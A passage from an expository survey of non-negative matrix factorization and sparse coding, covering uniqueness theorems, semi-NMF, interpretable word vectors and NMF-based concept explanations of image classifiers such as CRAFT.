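Separability prevents a wider cone. Each piece has a pixel that no other piece uses, so the brightness of that pixel gives the amount of the piece in any mixture. A negative amount would make the pixel negative, which is not allowed. Complete sampling helps rule out narrower cones. If a figure's left arm were raised exactly when its right arm was, one direction showing both arms raised would fit the images as well as a separate direction for each arm. Images with only one arm raised fit that combined direction poorly.

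Their theorem states that under these rules every exact non-negative factorization with A × P directions consists of the true pieces, whatever algorithm finds it. This is slightly too strong. With two lamps that can each be in one of two places, there are four images and A × P is also four, so a dictionary can simply store each image whole. The proof needs three linearly independent images that lack any given piece, but here only two images lack it. Larger collections have far more images than directions, so a dictionary cannot store every image whole.

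To test the idea, Donoho and Stodden built a collection called Swimmer. It has 256 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing a stick figure with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb has four possible positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions but did not isolate the torso. Faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the directions learned for the limbs.

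The torso violates the rules because it is the same in every image. The faint copies can appear because every image contains exactly one position of each limb. If each of the 16 limb pieces includes a quarter of the torso's brightness, the four pieces in any image add up to one complete torso. The reconstruction is exact however the limbs share the torso, even if one limb carries all of it. A seventeenth direction could represent the torso separately, but the faint copies would fit equally well. Non-negativity can't separate a part from its surroundings if the part is present in every image.

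The Swimmer dataset supports Lee and Seung's idea that NMF can find the real parts of a scene, but Donoho and Stodden designed it for this purpose. Photographs of faces fall far short of the theorem's conditions. Every face has a nose, much as every swimmer has a torso. Noses also vary continuously in shape, and no collection of photographs pairs every nose with every mouth. The theorem therefore doesn't explain Lee and Seung's 1999 result.

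The rules also differ from those of independent component analysis (ICA). A limb can be in only one position at a time, so the coefficients for its four positions are not independent, and Donoho and Stodden pointed out that an ICA model does not apply to such images.

Later theorems weakened the requirements. Some replaced complete sampling with the condition that the codes vary enough for the cone they span to contain a round cone like the one described above, and that the rows of the dictionary do too. Other researchers showed that separability alone lets a fast algorithm find the factorization, although exact NMF is intractable in general. All these conditions concern the data and the true factors, so an analyst who doesn't know the true factors can rarely check the conditions in advance.

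### Codes for a known dictionary

NMF has to find a dictionary and a code together. When the dictionary is already known, the remaining question is how many non-negative codes reconstruct a given vector. The answer depends on the vector, as the dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) shows.

The vector (1, 0) has infinitely many signed codes. For any number t,

(1, 0) = (1 − t)·(1, 0) − t·(0, 1) + t·(1, 1)

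The second coefficient is −t and the third is t, so both are non-negative only if t is 0. The only non-negative code is therefore (1, 0, 0). Non-negativity alone determines this code, without a sparsity requirement, and it is also the sparsest code.

For (2, 1), the codes are (2 − t, 1 − t, t), which are non-negative when t is between 0 and 1. These non-negative codes form a segment from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), so the sign constraint does not pick out a single code. Counting zeros does not either, since both ends have two nonzero coefficients. The sign constraint does pick out a single code for (1, 0), because that vector lies on the edge of the dictionary's cone, where only one direction can contribute, while (2, 1) lies inside the cone.

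In both cases the codes differ by multiples of (1, 1, −1), a set of coefficients that rebuilds the zero vector. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (Wang, Xu and Tang, 2010) restates a test for uniqueness. Every non-negative code with at most s nonzero coefficients is the only non-negative code for its vector if and only if each nonzero set of coefficients that rebuilds zero has at least s + 1 positive and s + 1 negative entries. The set (1, 1, −1) has only one negative entry, so the dictionary fails the test even for s = 1, as the two non-negative codes for the vector (1, 1) confirm.

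A dictionary of half-lit pictures does better. On the four-pixel screen, its directions are the top, bottom, left and right halves. Top plus bottom gives a fully lit screen, and so does left plus right, so the coefficients (1, 1, −1, −1) give zero. Any other coefficients that give zero are a multiple of these. Since two are positive and two are negative, the dictionary passes the test for s = 1. The top half has infinitely many signed codes, including "left plus right minus bottom", but its only non-negative code is the top half itself. The fully lit screen has two nonzero coefficients, and top plus bottom describes it as well as left plus right does.

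Wang and colleagues also proved that when there are more directions than dimensions, the data must have at least 2s + 1 dimensions for every non-negative code with s nonzero coefficients to be unique. The half-lit pictures have exactly this minimum for s = 1, which is three dimensions, because any three of their pixels determine the fourth.

### When a sparse non-negative code is the only one

Checking every set of coefficients that rebuilds zero is impractical for a large dictionary. In *Sparse non-negative solution of a linear system of equations is unique*, Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008) gave a more general guarantee for non-negative data and a non-negative dictionary: a vector with a sufficiently sparse non-negative code has no other non-negative code. *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations* (2008) extends this to any dictionary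 whose directions all have a positive dot product with some single vector. The required sparsity depends on the dictionary's coherence, which measures how similar its directions are.

The condition on h means that all the directions lie strictly on one side of a flat surface through the origin. A dictionary without negative entries always satisfies it, since h can be the vector of ones. It also explains what non-negativity has to do with sparsity penalties. Rescale each direction zᵢ so that its dot product with h is exactly 1. If the coefficients yᵢ rebuild the vector x, taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

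h · x = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ

The left side doesn't depend on the code, so every non-negative code for x has the same sum. The most common sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum, so here it is the same for every non-negative code. In the example with three directions, h = (1, 1) shrinks the third direction from (1, 1) to (1/2, 1/2), and the codes for (2, 1) then run from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 2), all with sum 3. At the third direction's original length, the second code was (1, 0, 1), and its penalty was lower because its sum was 2, but only because (1, 1) is longer. If a sparse code is the only non-negative code for x, any method that finds an exact non-negative code will find it, with or without a penalty.

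Wang and colleagues proved that the half-space condition is also necessary. Without it, some non-negative mixture of directions adds up to zero, and adding any amount of that mixture to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The simplest such mixture is a direction plus its opposite, so rewriting a signed code as non-negative by doubling the dictionary to include each direction's opposite always destroys uniqueness.

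Many overcomplete dictionaries fail the condition that some half-space contains all their directions. When they do, no degree of sparsity can make a non-negative code unique. If the entries of n directions in m dimensions are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, a classical formula gives the chance that the condition holds. For 40 directions in 10 dimensions, it is about one in 1,900. Wang and colleagues note that once there are more than twice as many directions as dimensions, this chance goes to zero as the dictionary grows. For random dictionaries of zeros and ones with an added row of ones, however, they proved uniqueness for codes whose number of nonzero coefficients grows in proportion to n. The earlier guarantee had allowed growth only in proportion to √n.

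### Fitting noisy data without a penalty

All these results assume an exact reconstruction, but real data contain noise. With more directions than dimensions, one would expect a method without a penalty to use the spare directions to fit the noise. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, showed that non-negative least squares can avoid this. The method minimizes the squared error over non-negative codes, without a penalty. They compared it with the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and requires the user to choose the penalty's strength.

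They found that a common half-space is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the directions are perpendicular to one another and the data are pure noise, so the correct code is zero everywhere. The best non-negative coefficient for each direction is its overlap with the noise if that overlap is positive, and zero otherwise. About half the coefficients are therefore positive and describe noise. Non-negativity makes the rest zero, but these zeros fall in random places.

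To prevent this, the directions have to lie well inside a common half-space. If the directions and some vector w all have length 1, and w has a dot product of at least τ > 0 with each direction, then contributions with non-negative coefficients can't cancel along w. The sum of the coefficients is therefore at most the length of the reconstruction divided by τ. If τ is 0.5, a reconstruction of length 10 has coefficients that sum to at most 20. A signed code has no such limit on the size of its coefficients, because it can give one direction a coefficient of 1,000 and mostly cancel it with −1,000 on a similar direction. For non-negative coefficients, the lasso's penalty also limits their sum. Slawski and Hein showed that, for pure noise, the least-squares objective splits into a modified measure of fit, a penalty of τ² times the squared sum of the coefficients, and a small remainder.

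If τ stays above a fixed value as the dictionary grows, the bound on the additional prediction error is of the same order as the lasso's. For k directions and data vectors of d numbers, its leading term grows like √(log k / d), so increasing k from a thousand to a million multiplies that term by only about 1.4. Non-negative least squares usually leaves some small positive coefficients on wrong directions. Slawski and Hein removed these with a threshold and proved that this can identify the correct directions when their true coefficients are large enough.

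The lasso's basic guarantee holds for any dictionary, whereas this one needs a large τ and has worse constants. Estimating individual coefficients also requires directions that are not too similar, because otherwise no method can tell which of them produced the data. This conflicts with the first requirement, since directions that resemble one another make τ large. Slawski and Hein constructed dictionaries that satisfy both requirements, and they described the set of dictionaries on which their method can beat the lasso as comparatively small.

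By 2013, mathematicians had shown that non-negativity can partly replace a sparsity penalty when the data and dictionary have the right geometry. An ideal parts-based dictionary lacks the geometry that Slawski and Hein's result requires. Parts that share no pixels are perpendicular, so for k parts τ is only 1/√k, and the sign constraint does little to prevent fitting noise.

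## Non-negative codes with unrestricted dictionaries, 2002 to 2018

### Data with negative entries

NMF suits brightness values and word counts, which are never negative, but a lot of data has entries of both signs. Analysts often subtract the average from each measurement first, which makes many values negative. The vectors that represent words in language software also include negative numbers.

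One remedy is to add a constant to the whole data matrix, just large enough to remove the negative values. Ding and colleagues tried this on Wave, a set of 5,000 test vectors from two classes, and used the codes to sort the vectors into two groups. Semi-NMF sorted 59.0 percent correctly on the original data but only 50.3 percent after the shift, about the same as k-means. Accuracy probably fell because the constant gives all the vectors a large component in common, and a dictionary of two directions has little capacity left to represent it.

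Hoyer handled negative values in image patches by putting positive and negative values in separate channels. This doubles the number of dimensions and treats a measurement and its opposite as unrelated. Semi-NMF avoids both problems because its dictionary can have negative entries.

### Semi-NMF as a softened k-means

Semi-NMF looks for the Z and Y that minimize

‖A − ZY‖² subject to Y ≥ 0

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. K-means minimizes the same quantity under a much stricter rule, which gives each column of Y a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Ding and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2010, arrived at semi-NMF by relaxing that rule. A data vector can then belong to several clusters at once, to different degrees, and the best possible fit can only improve.

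They illustrated this with seven vectors of five numbers each. K-means put the first three vectors in one cluster and the last four in another. Semi-NMF with two directions gave the same clusters if each vector was assigned to the direction with the larger coefficient. The first vector had the code (0.61, 0.12) and the seventh had (0.84, 1.16). Anyone who read the first coefficient alone as a degree of membership would wrongly conclude that the seventh vector belonged more strongly to the first direction's cluster than the first vector did.

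### The two updates

The algorithm alternates between the factors. With the code fixed, nothing restricts the dictionary, so the best Z is the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem:

Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹

The code still has to stay non-negative, and for this step Ding and colleagues adapted Lee and Seung's multiplicative update. The original rule multiplies Y by the ratio of ZᵀA to ZᵀZY, which is safe only because neither matrix has negative entries. With a signed dictionary, both can. For example, take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 1), a data vector a = (2, 1) and a starting code y = (1, 1). Then

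Zᵀa = (2, −1) and ZᵀZy = (0, 1)

so the original rule would divide by zero for the first coefficient and turn the second into −1.

Ding and colleagues therefore split each matrix M into M⁺ − M⁻, where M⁺ contains the positive entries and M⁻ contains the negative ones with their signs removed. The rate at which half the squared error changes with Y is then a difference between two non-negative matrices:

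ZᵀZY − ZᵀA = [(ZᵀA)⁻ + (ZᵀZ)⁺Y] − [(ZᵀA)⁺ + (ZᵀZ)⁻Y]

The first bracket contains everything that pushes a coefficient down, and the second contains everything that pushes it up. Their ratio can't be negative, so it can serve as a multiplier:

Y ← Y ∘ √( [(ZᵀA)⁺ + (ZᵀZ)⁻Y] / [(ZᵀA)⁻ + (ZᵀZ)⁺Y] )

In the example, the upward terms are (3, 1) and the downward terms are (1, 3). The update multiplies the first coefficient by √3 and divides the second by √3, which gives a code of about (1.73, 0.58). The squared error falls from 4 to about 0.89, and further updates approach the exact code, (3, 1).

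The square root comes from the proof that the error never rises. In that proof, Ding and colleagues, like Lee and Seung, minimized a simpler function in place of the error. Let N be the upward term for a coefficient, D the downward term, and u the factor that multiplies the coefficient. Apart from a constant and a positive multiplier, the simpler function is Du² − 2N log u, which is lowest at u = √(N/D).

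Multiplication can't change a coefficient of zero, so Ding and colleagues started from the k-means code with 0.2 added to every entry. In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Kumar (2014) instead solved exactly for one row of the code at a time, which takes about as much computation per round and converges considerably faster.

### Codes with almost no zeros

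Ding and colleagues tested semi-NMF on seven real data sets, and it recovered the known classes more accurately than k-means on all seven. On Ionosphere, which has both positive and negative measurements, semi-NMF was 59 percent accurate and k-means 42 percent. But the codes were not sparse. Between 82 and 99.9 percent of the coefficients were nonzero, even though the researchers counted any coefficient below a thousandth of its direction's average as zero.

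Requiring non-negative coefficients produces far fewer zeros in semi-NMF than in NMF. This is because semi-NMF can widen the dictionary's cone beyond the positive orthant until it contains the data, which can then be reconstructed without subtracting any dictionary elements.

### Raising every coefficient above zero

A short calculation shows how little a non-negative code rules out when the dictionary is free. Suppose A = ZY, where Y has entries of both signs. For each row of Y, choose a number large enough that adding it to the whole row removes the negative entries, and collect these k numbers in a vector c. Raising the coefficients in this way adds Zc to every reconstruction. One extra direction, −Zc, with the coefficient 1 for every data vector, takes it away again:

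ZY = Z(Y + c1ᵀ) + (−Zc)1ᵀ

Here 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The product has not changed, and every coefficient on the right is non-negative.

The two-pixel pictures (3, 1) and (1, 3) make a small example. With the fully lit picture (1, 1) and the lit bottom half (0, 1) as directions, their codes are (3, −2) and (1, 2). Only the second row of the code contains a negative number, so c can be (0, 2). The extra direction is then (0, −2), a bottom half with negative light:

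(3, 1) = 3·(1, 1) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(0, −2)

(1, 3) = 1·(1, 1) + 4·(0, 1) + 1·(0, −2)

The code is now non-negative, but the bottom of the first picture still receives 3 units of light and loses 2. The coefficients on the lit bottom half are also harder to interpret now. A picture that did not use this direction before the shift would now have a coefficient of 2, while the picture from which the original code subtracted the most has a coefficient of 0.

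The shift doesn't change the original directions, so the 49 eigenfaces from Lee and Seung's experiment, together with one constant picture, form a semi-NMF dictionary that rebuilds the photographs as accurately as PCA does. The same is true of any dictionary made by mixing the eigenfaces with an invertible matrix and adding a constant picture. Since all these dictionaries satisfy the constraint, it can't explain why one is more readable than another.

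Some models, such as sparse autoencoders, add a constant vector, or bias, to every reconstruction. This bias can include −Zc, so the shift needs no extra direction. The coefficients still need a lower bound, because any coefficient below −c for a new data vector would remain negative after the shift.

Gillis and Kumar proved a version without this limit. Any product of a k-direction dictionary and a signed code is also the product of a dictionary with k + 1 directions and a non-negative code. Their extra direction is minus the sum of the others, so the k + 1 directions sum to zero. Adding the same number to every entry of a code therefore leaves the product unchanged, and a large enough number removes the negative entries. For the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the extra direction is (−1, −1). The vector (2, −3) has the signed code (2, −3), which becomes (2, −3, 0) when the extra direction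 is included. Adding 3 to every entry gives the non-negative code (5, 0, 3).

The best semi-NMF with k directions therefore fits the data at least as well as the best unconstrained factorization with k − 1. For a dictionary of 100 directions, the sign constraint reduces accuracy by at most the amount that the hundredth direction adds to an unconstrained factorization.

Often the constraint does not make the approximation any worse. Gillis and Kumar showed that an exact factorization needs no extra direction if and only if all the nonzero data vectors lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin. Non-negative data always meet this condition, and their best unconstrained approximation usually does too. When it does, transforming the output of the singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard calculation behind PCA, gives the best semi-NMF. The resulting code typically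 has a single zero in each row, so each direction is absent from only one data vector. Gillis and Kumar questioned whether semi-NMF of non-negative data makes sense. Five of the seven data sets that Ding and colleagues used were non-negative.

The half-space condition also explains why semi-NMF nearly matched the SVD on Ding and colleagues' seven small vectors, with a reconstruction error of 0.27944 compared with 0.27940. The seven SVD codes printed in their paper all have a positive dot product with (−1, 1), so they lie on one side of a line through the origin, and a semi-NMF with two directions can match the SVD's error exactly. Ding and colleagues concluded that semi-NMF had gained interpretability without losing accuracy, but the similar errors were to be expected whether or not the directions were easier to interpret.

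Large cancellations are possible too. Gillis and Kumar considered fitting the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) with only two directions. The directions (1, δ) and (−1, δ) fit the first two vectors increasingly well as δ shrinks, but the third vector needs a coefficient of 1/(2δ) on both. At δ = 0.01, a vector of length 1 has two coefficients of 50 on directions that almost cancel each other. Since the fit keeps improving as δ approaches zero but is never exact, there is no best solution. Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice.

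### A second requirement

A non-negative code therefore favours particular directions only when combined with another requirement. In NMF, that requirement is a non-negative dictionary, which can't contain a picture like (0, −2). Requiring sparsity also discourages the shift, because adding a constant to a row turns all its zeros into positive numbers. So does a penalty on activity, because the shift would increase the penalty for every data vector. Gillis and Kumar suggested adding sparsity to the code of semi-NMF, while later work on language models imposed it on a semi-NMF dictionary made of neurons.

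Ding and colleagues instead restricted the dictionary. In their convex-NMF, each direction has to be a weighted average of data vectors, so Z = AW for some non-negative matrix W. Only 49 to 64 percent of the coefficients were then nonzero. The reconstruction is AWY, which would be perfect if WY were the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each entry of WY is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. Fitting the data therefore pushes many entries of W and Y toward zero.

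On the seven small vectors, with all directions scaled to length 1, the convex-NMF directions were at a distance of 0.08 from the k-means averages, compared with 0.53 for the semi-NMF directions. Convex-NMF directions thus resemble typical examples of a cluster, which are easy to recognize but are not parts. Because of the restriction, convex-NMF recovered the known classes slightly less accurately than semi-NMF on all seven data sets.

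Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), had already combined non-negativity with a penalty on the code, although he kept the data and the dictionary non-negative as well. He started from sparse coding, a method that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which may have either sign. His version minimizes

½‖A − ZY‖² + λ · (the sum of all entries of Y)

with Z and Y non-negative and every direction of length 1. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fixed length matters because one could otherwise escape the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

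Hoyer tested this on artificial images of 3 by 3 pixels. He made each image by mixing ten features, the six horizontal and vertical bars and the four double bars, with sparse random coefficients. With ten directions, one more than the number of pixels, non-negative sparse coding recovered all ten features. NMF found the six single bars with six directions, but with ten it missed even some of those.

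Learning double bars doesn't improve NMF's reconstruction, because two single bars already add up to a double bar. The penalty favors learning them because they reduce the sum of the coefficients. To light the six pixels of a double bar to brightness 1, the double-bar direction needs a coefficient of √6, or about 2.45, while two single bars need √3 each, or about 3.46 in total. Hoyer argued that parts-based representations need both non-negativity and sparsity. The experiment supports only the claim about sparsity, since both methods in it were non-negative.

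*Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) distinguishes, in a model of the visual system, between learning a non-negative code and learning a signed code and then deleting its negative coefficients. For the picture (3, 1), deleting the −2 from the signed code (3, −2) produces the picture (3, 3), with a squared error of 4. The best non-negative code, (2, 0), has a squared error of 2. The difference grows when the dictionary is also learned, because its directions then adapt to being combined without subtraction.

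### Word vectors and the intruder test

Word vectors were an early way to try these methods on language. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute the numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. A single position in the list, called a dimension, rarely means anything to a reader. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) looked at the GloVe dimensions where "mathematics" has its largest values. The top words on one of them were "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses".

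Factorizing a matrix of word vectors, with one column per word, gives each word a new code. People interpret a direction by looking at the words with the largest coefficients on it. They usually measure how well this works using the word-intrusion test, which Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models.

The experimenter chooses a direction and takes the four words with the largest coefficients. The fifth word, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of the ranking for this direction but from the top tenth for some other direction. A judge sees the five words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder, such as "identity" in the list "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". Guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time, so a much higher score means that the four top words visibly belong together. The test ignores the other end of the ranking, so a signed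 code gets no credit if the words with large negative coefficients also share a meaning.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, applied this test to word codes that were both non-negative and sparse. Because their method imposes both properties together, its success does not show which one made the codes interpretable. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, cite the 2012 paper twice, once as evidence that sparsity improves interpretability and once as evidence that non-negativity does.

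### Signed and non-negative codes for words

Faruqui and colleagues came close to separating the two properties, because they built sparse codes both without and with a non-negativity constraint. They started with four sets of word vectors, which had between 48 and 300 dimensions, and learned dictionaries with ten or twenty times as many directions. The unconstrained code penalized the absolute size of the coefficients, and between 91 and 98 percent of them were zero. The other code added a non-negativity constraint based on Hoyer's method. They wrote that this constraint applied only to the code. Their printed objective also restricts the dictionary, but a non-negative dictionary with a non-negative code could not have reproduced the negative numbers in the word vectors.

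They ran the intrusion test on the signed codes but not the non-negative ones. Three judges found the intruder in 57 percent of the lists from the original vectors and in 71 percent of those from the sparse signed codes. So a code can become more readable without being non-negative, although the sparse codes differed from the original vectors in both sparsity and number of directions.

Faruqui and colleagues used the non-negative codes only as a step towards binary ones, in which every positive coefficient becomes 1. The signed and non-negative codes had the same dictionary size and penalty strength, but the same penalty can produce different levels of sparsity, and they report no sparsity figures for the non-negative codes. The binary codes scored on average 0.6 points higher than the signed ones over seven tasks, such as judging word similarity and classifying questions. That difference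 could come from the non-negativity constraint, the sparsity or the conversion to binary values. None of the tasks measured how readable the codes were.

Subramanian and colleagues justified non-negativity by arguing that people describe things by the features they have, and rarely by those they lack. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but would hardly add that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. Their method, SPINE, is an early sparse autoencoder that reconstructs 300-dimensional word vectors from one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The hidden units use a ReLU capped at 1, so every coefficient lies between 0 and 1.

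Two penalties make the SPINE codes sparse. The first applies to any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15, which also limits how far a shift can raise that unit's coefficients. The second is proportional to z(1 − z) for each coefficient z. This is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest halfway between, so it pushes each coefficient toward 0 or 1.

For the intrusion test, Subramanian and colleagues chose 300 of the 1,000 units at random, gave each unit's word list to three online workers and took the majority answer. They compared SPINE with the original vectors and with Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding.

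| Study | Word vectors | Code | Directions | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | four collections | original, signed | 48 to 300 | 57% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | four collections | sparse, signed | 500 to 3,000 | 71% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | original, signed | 300 | 23% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | sparse coding, described as non-negative | 1,000 | 28% |
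| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | SPINE, non-negative | 1,000 | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | original, signed | 300 | 26% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | sparse coding, described as non-negative | 1,000 | 42% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | SPINE, non-negative | 1,000 | 75% |

The two studies' scores aren't comparable, because Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each collection, while Subramanian and colleagues drew theirs at random. This may be why the original vectors did so much better in the earlier study.

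In the later study, SPINE differs from the original vectors in sign, sparsity and size, so the comparison with sparse coding is more informative. If the sparse codes were non-negative, as Subramanian and colleagues describe them, the two methods had the same sign constraint and the same number of directions, and something else must explain the 40-point gap between them on GloVe. Possible explanations include sparsity, which Subramanian and colleagues did not match between the methods, and the form of the penalty. They concluded that their results strengthen the case for non-negativity as well as sparsity, but they did not test a signed version of SPINE.

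They did vary other properties of SPINE while keeping its codes non-negative. When they replaced the two penalties with the standard one on the sum of the coefficients, each unit's top words were less coherent by an automatic measure, at the same reconstruction error. Their explanation is that the standard penalty doesn't depend on how the zeros are distributed. It is the same whether one unit is off for every word or two units are each off for half the words, but in the first case a unit is wasted.

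Codes with 500 units were less readable, and codes with 2,000 or more were more readable but did much worse on language tasks. Subramanian and colleagues point to the extreme case of one unit per word, which would be very easy to interpret but of little use for those tasks. This case corresponds to an NMF dictionary that stores every face whole.

Negative coefficients can also be readable if the directions have names from the start. *Word Equations* (2020) expresses each word as a sparse signed sum of other words and grammatical features. The entry for "carbon" begins with 0.79 of "nitrogen", minus 0.38 of a feature for capitalization, plus 0.3 of "fossil". The negative term makes sense because people seldom write "carbon" with a capital letter. However, the entry for "reefs" includes minus 0.025 of "demon", which is hard to interpret.

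## Factorizing the activations of neural networks, 2018 to 2024

### Neurons in place of pixels

From 2018, researchers applied the same methods to activations, the intermediate values that a trained network computes. They began with image classifiers, whose activations happen to suit NMF.

A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier at the time, applies the same detectors, called channels, at every position in an image. For a standard-sized photograph, the convolutional layers of ResNet50, a widely used example, output a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels at each. Making each position a column gives a matrix A with 49 columns of 2,048 numbers. In A ≈ ZY, each column of Z is a group of channels that tend to be active together, and each row of Y shows where in the image that group is active. Most of these classifiers used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero,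 so A usually has no negative entries.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, factorized the layers of the classifier GoogLeNet in this way to make a display that a person could take in. A layer has tens of thousands of neurons, but their published code makes only six groups by default. Each image is factorized separately, so the groups describe only that image. *Deep Feature Factorization*, also from 2018, factorized several images together, so that one direction could mark the same object part in all of them.

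Olah and colleagues wrote that the non-negativity constraint makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations, but that in their experience the groups seem more independent and meaningful. They did not test this impression. They also estimated each group's effect on the output from gradients, which give a linear approximation, and did not change the group's activity to measure the effect directly.

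### Concepts that can be turned back into predictions

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, started from a method called ACE. It cuts images into segments, clusters the segments' activations with k-means and treats each cluster as a concept. ACE discards outlying segments and reduces the rest to cluster membership, so nobody can calculate how much of the network's information the concepts retain. Zhang and colleagues replaced the clustering of segments with a factorization:

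1. Cut the classifier in two at a late layer.
2. Run the training images of one class through the first part, and collect the activation vector at every position.
3. Factorize these vectors with NMF.
4. For a new image, keep the dictionary fixed and compute a non-negative code for each position.
5. Rebuild the activations from the code, and let the second part of the network make its prediction from them.

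In many classifiers the second part only averages over the positions and applies one linear layer. The score for a class then splits exactly into contributions from the concepts:

score = ȳ₁(w · z₁) + ȳ₂(w · z₂) + … + w · u + b

Here ȳᵢ is the average coefficient of direction zᵢ, w is the class's weight vector, b is a constant, and u is the average residual of the factorization. The coefficients and directions are non-negative, but w has entries of both signs. For example, a direction (1, 2) with weights (0.5, −0.4) contributes −0.3 to the score per unit of its coefficient. One concept can therefore cancel another's effect on the score, even though concepts cannot cancel each other in the activations.

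Zhang and colleagues also used step 5 as a test. They replaced the activations with their reconstruction and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, for every class of ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) and of CUB (200 species of bird), with 5 to 50 directions per class. PCA preserved the predictions best and k-means worst. NMF came close to PCA, but the gap grew with the number of directions. One would expect this order, because k-means is the most restricted of the three methods and PCA the least.

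### A matching test with 157 people

Zhang and colleagues then compared the three methods for readability. They recruited 157 people online and assigned each to one of nine groups, one for each method on each of three combinations of network and dataset. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by sample images, matched that region. They did this for 15 images after five practice ones, and also described each concept in one or two words. The five concepts were the directions with the highest weights among the 10 that each method had learned per class. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

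| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA significantly in all three rows, but it beat k-means significantly only in the second. Participants' descriptions of the same concept agreed more for NMF than for PCA in every row, but significantly so only for birds. Ratings of how well people understood the explanations did not differ significantly.

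NMF and k-means have non-negative codes, while PCA codes are signed and are also the least sparse of the three. The results therefore fit the view that signed codes are harder to read and the view that sparse codes are easier to read about equally well. The table is evidence against the idea that more zeros are always better, since k-means has the sparsest codes and never came first.

The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage. PCA does not determine which end of a direction is positive, and Zhang and colleagues illustrated each concept with the images that scored highest on it, which shows only one end. To highlight a region, they rescaled the map of coefficients to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5. This keeps coefficients above 2 on an NMF map that runs from 0 to 4, but on a PCA map that runs from −3 to 1 it keeps everything above −1, including zero and negative coefficients.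 If they applied the rule unchanged to PCA, some participants had to match regions that did not contain the concept.

Zhang and colleagues explained PCA's poor result differently. They assumed that only positive amounts of a concept are meaningful in a ReLU network, so a direction from the average activation toward negative values would not represent a concept. This is plausible for ReLU layers, but it gives no reason to expect the same result in layers with negative activations.

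### Crops, sub-concepts and a causal measure

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, built a more elaborate method on NMF. They chose it partly because earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, had reported that its concepts were meaningful to people. CRAFT proceeds as follows:

1. Take the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut crops from them, resize each crop and run it through the first part of the network. Averaging over positions gives one activation vector per crop.
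3. Factorize these vectors with NMF, and illustrate each direction with the crops that have the largest coefficients on it.
4. If a concept is still unclear, take the tenth of the crops with the largest coefficients on it and factorize their activations at an earlier layer, which gives sub-concepts.
5. Measure how much each concept matters by changing its coefficients and running the rest of the network.

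Averaging in step 2 lets grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom share a direction. The resulting concepts can be used to explain errors. For example, when ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, CRAFT traced the error mainly to two concepts from the shovel class, dirt and the ski pants of people clearing snow.

Step 5 goes further than the gradients in the earlier work. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score. The importance of concept i, called its total Sobol index, is

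Sᵢ = (average variance of the score when only the i-th multiplier varies) / (total variance of the score)

If the score were 2m₁ + m₂, with independent multipliers m₁ and m₂, the indices would be 0.8 and 0.2. When concepts interact, each index includes its share of the interactions.

A non-negative code makes this kind of intervention easier to interpret. Setting an NMF coefficient to zero removes something that the reconstruction had added. PCA normally measures from the average, so a zero coefficient means an average amount of the concept, not its absence. The importance measure doesn't depend on NMF, however. Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, measured how far the class score fell, and found that Sobol indices ranked the concepts better than an older gradient-based score. They report the same advantage with PCA and ICA.

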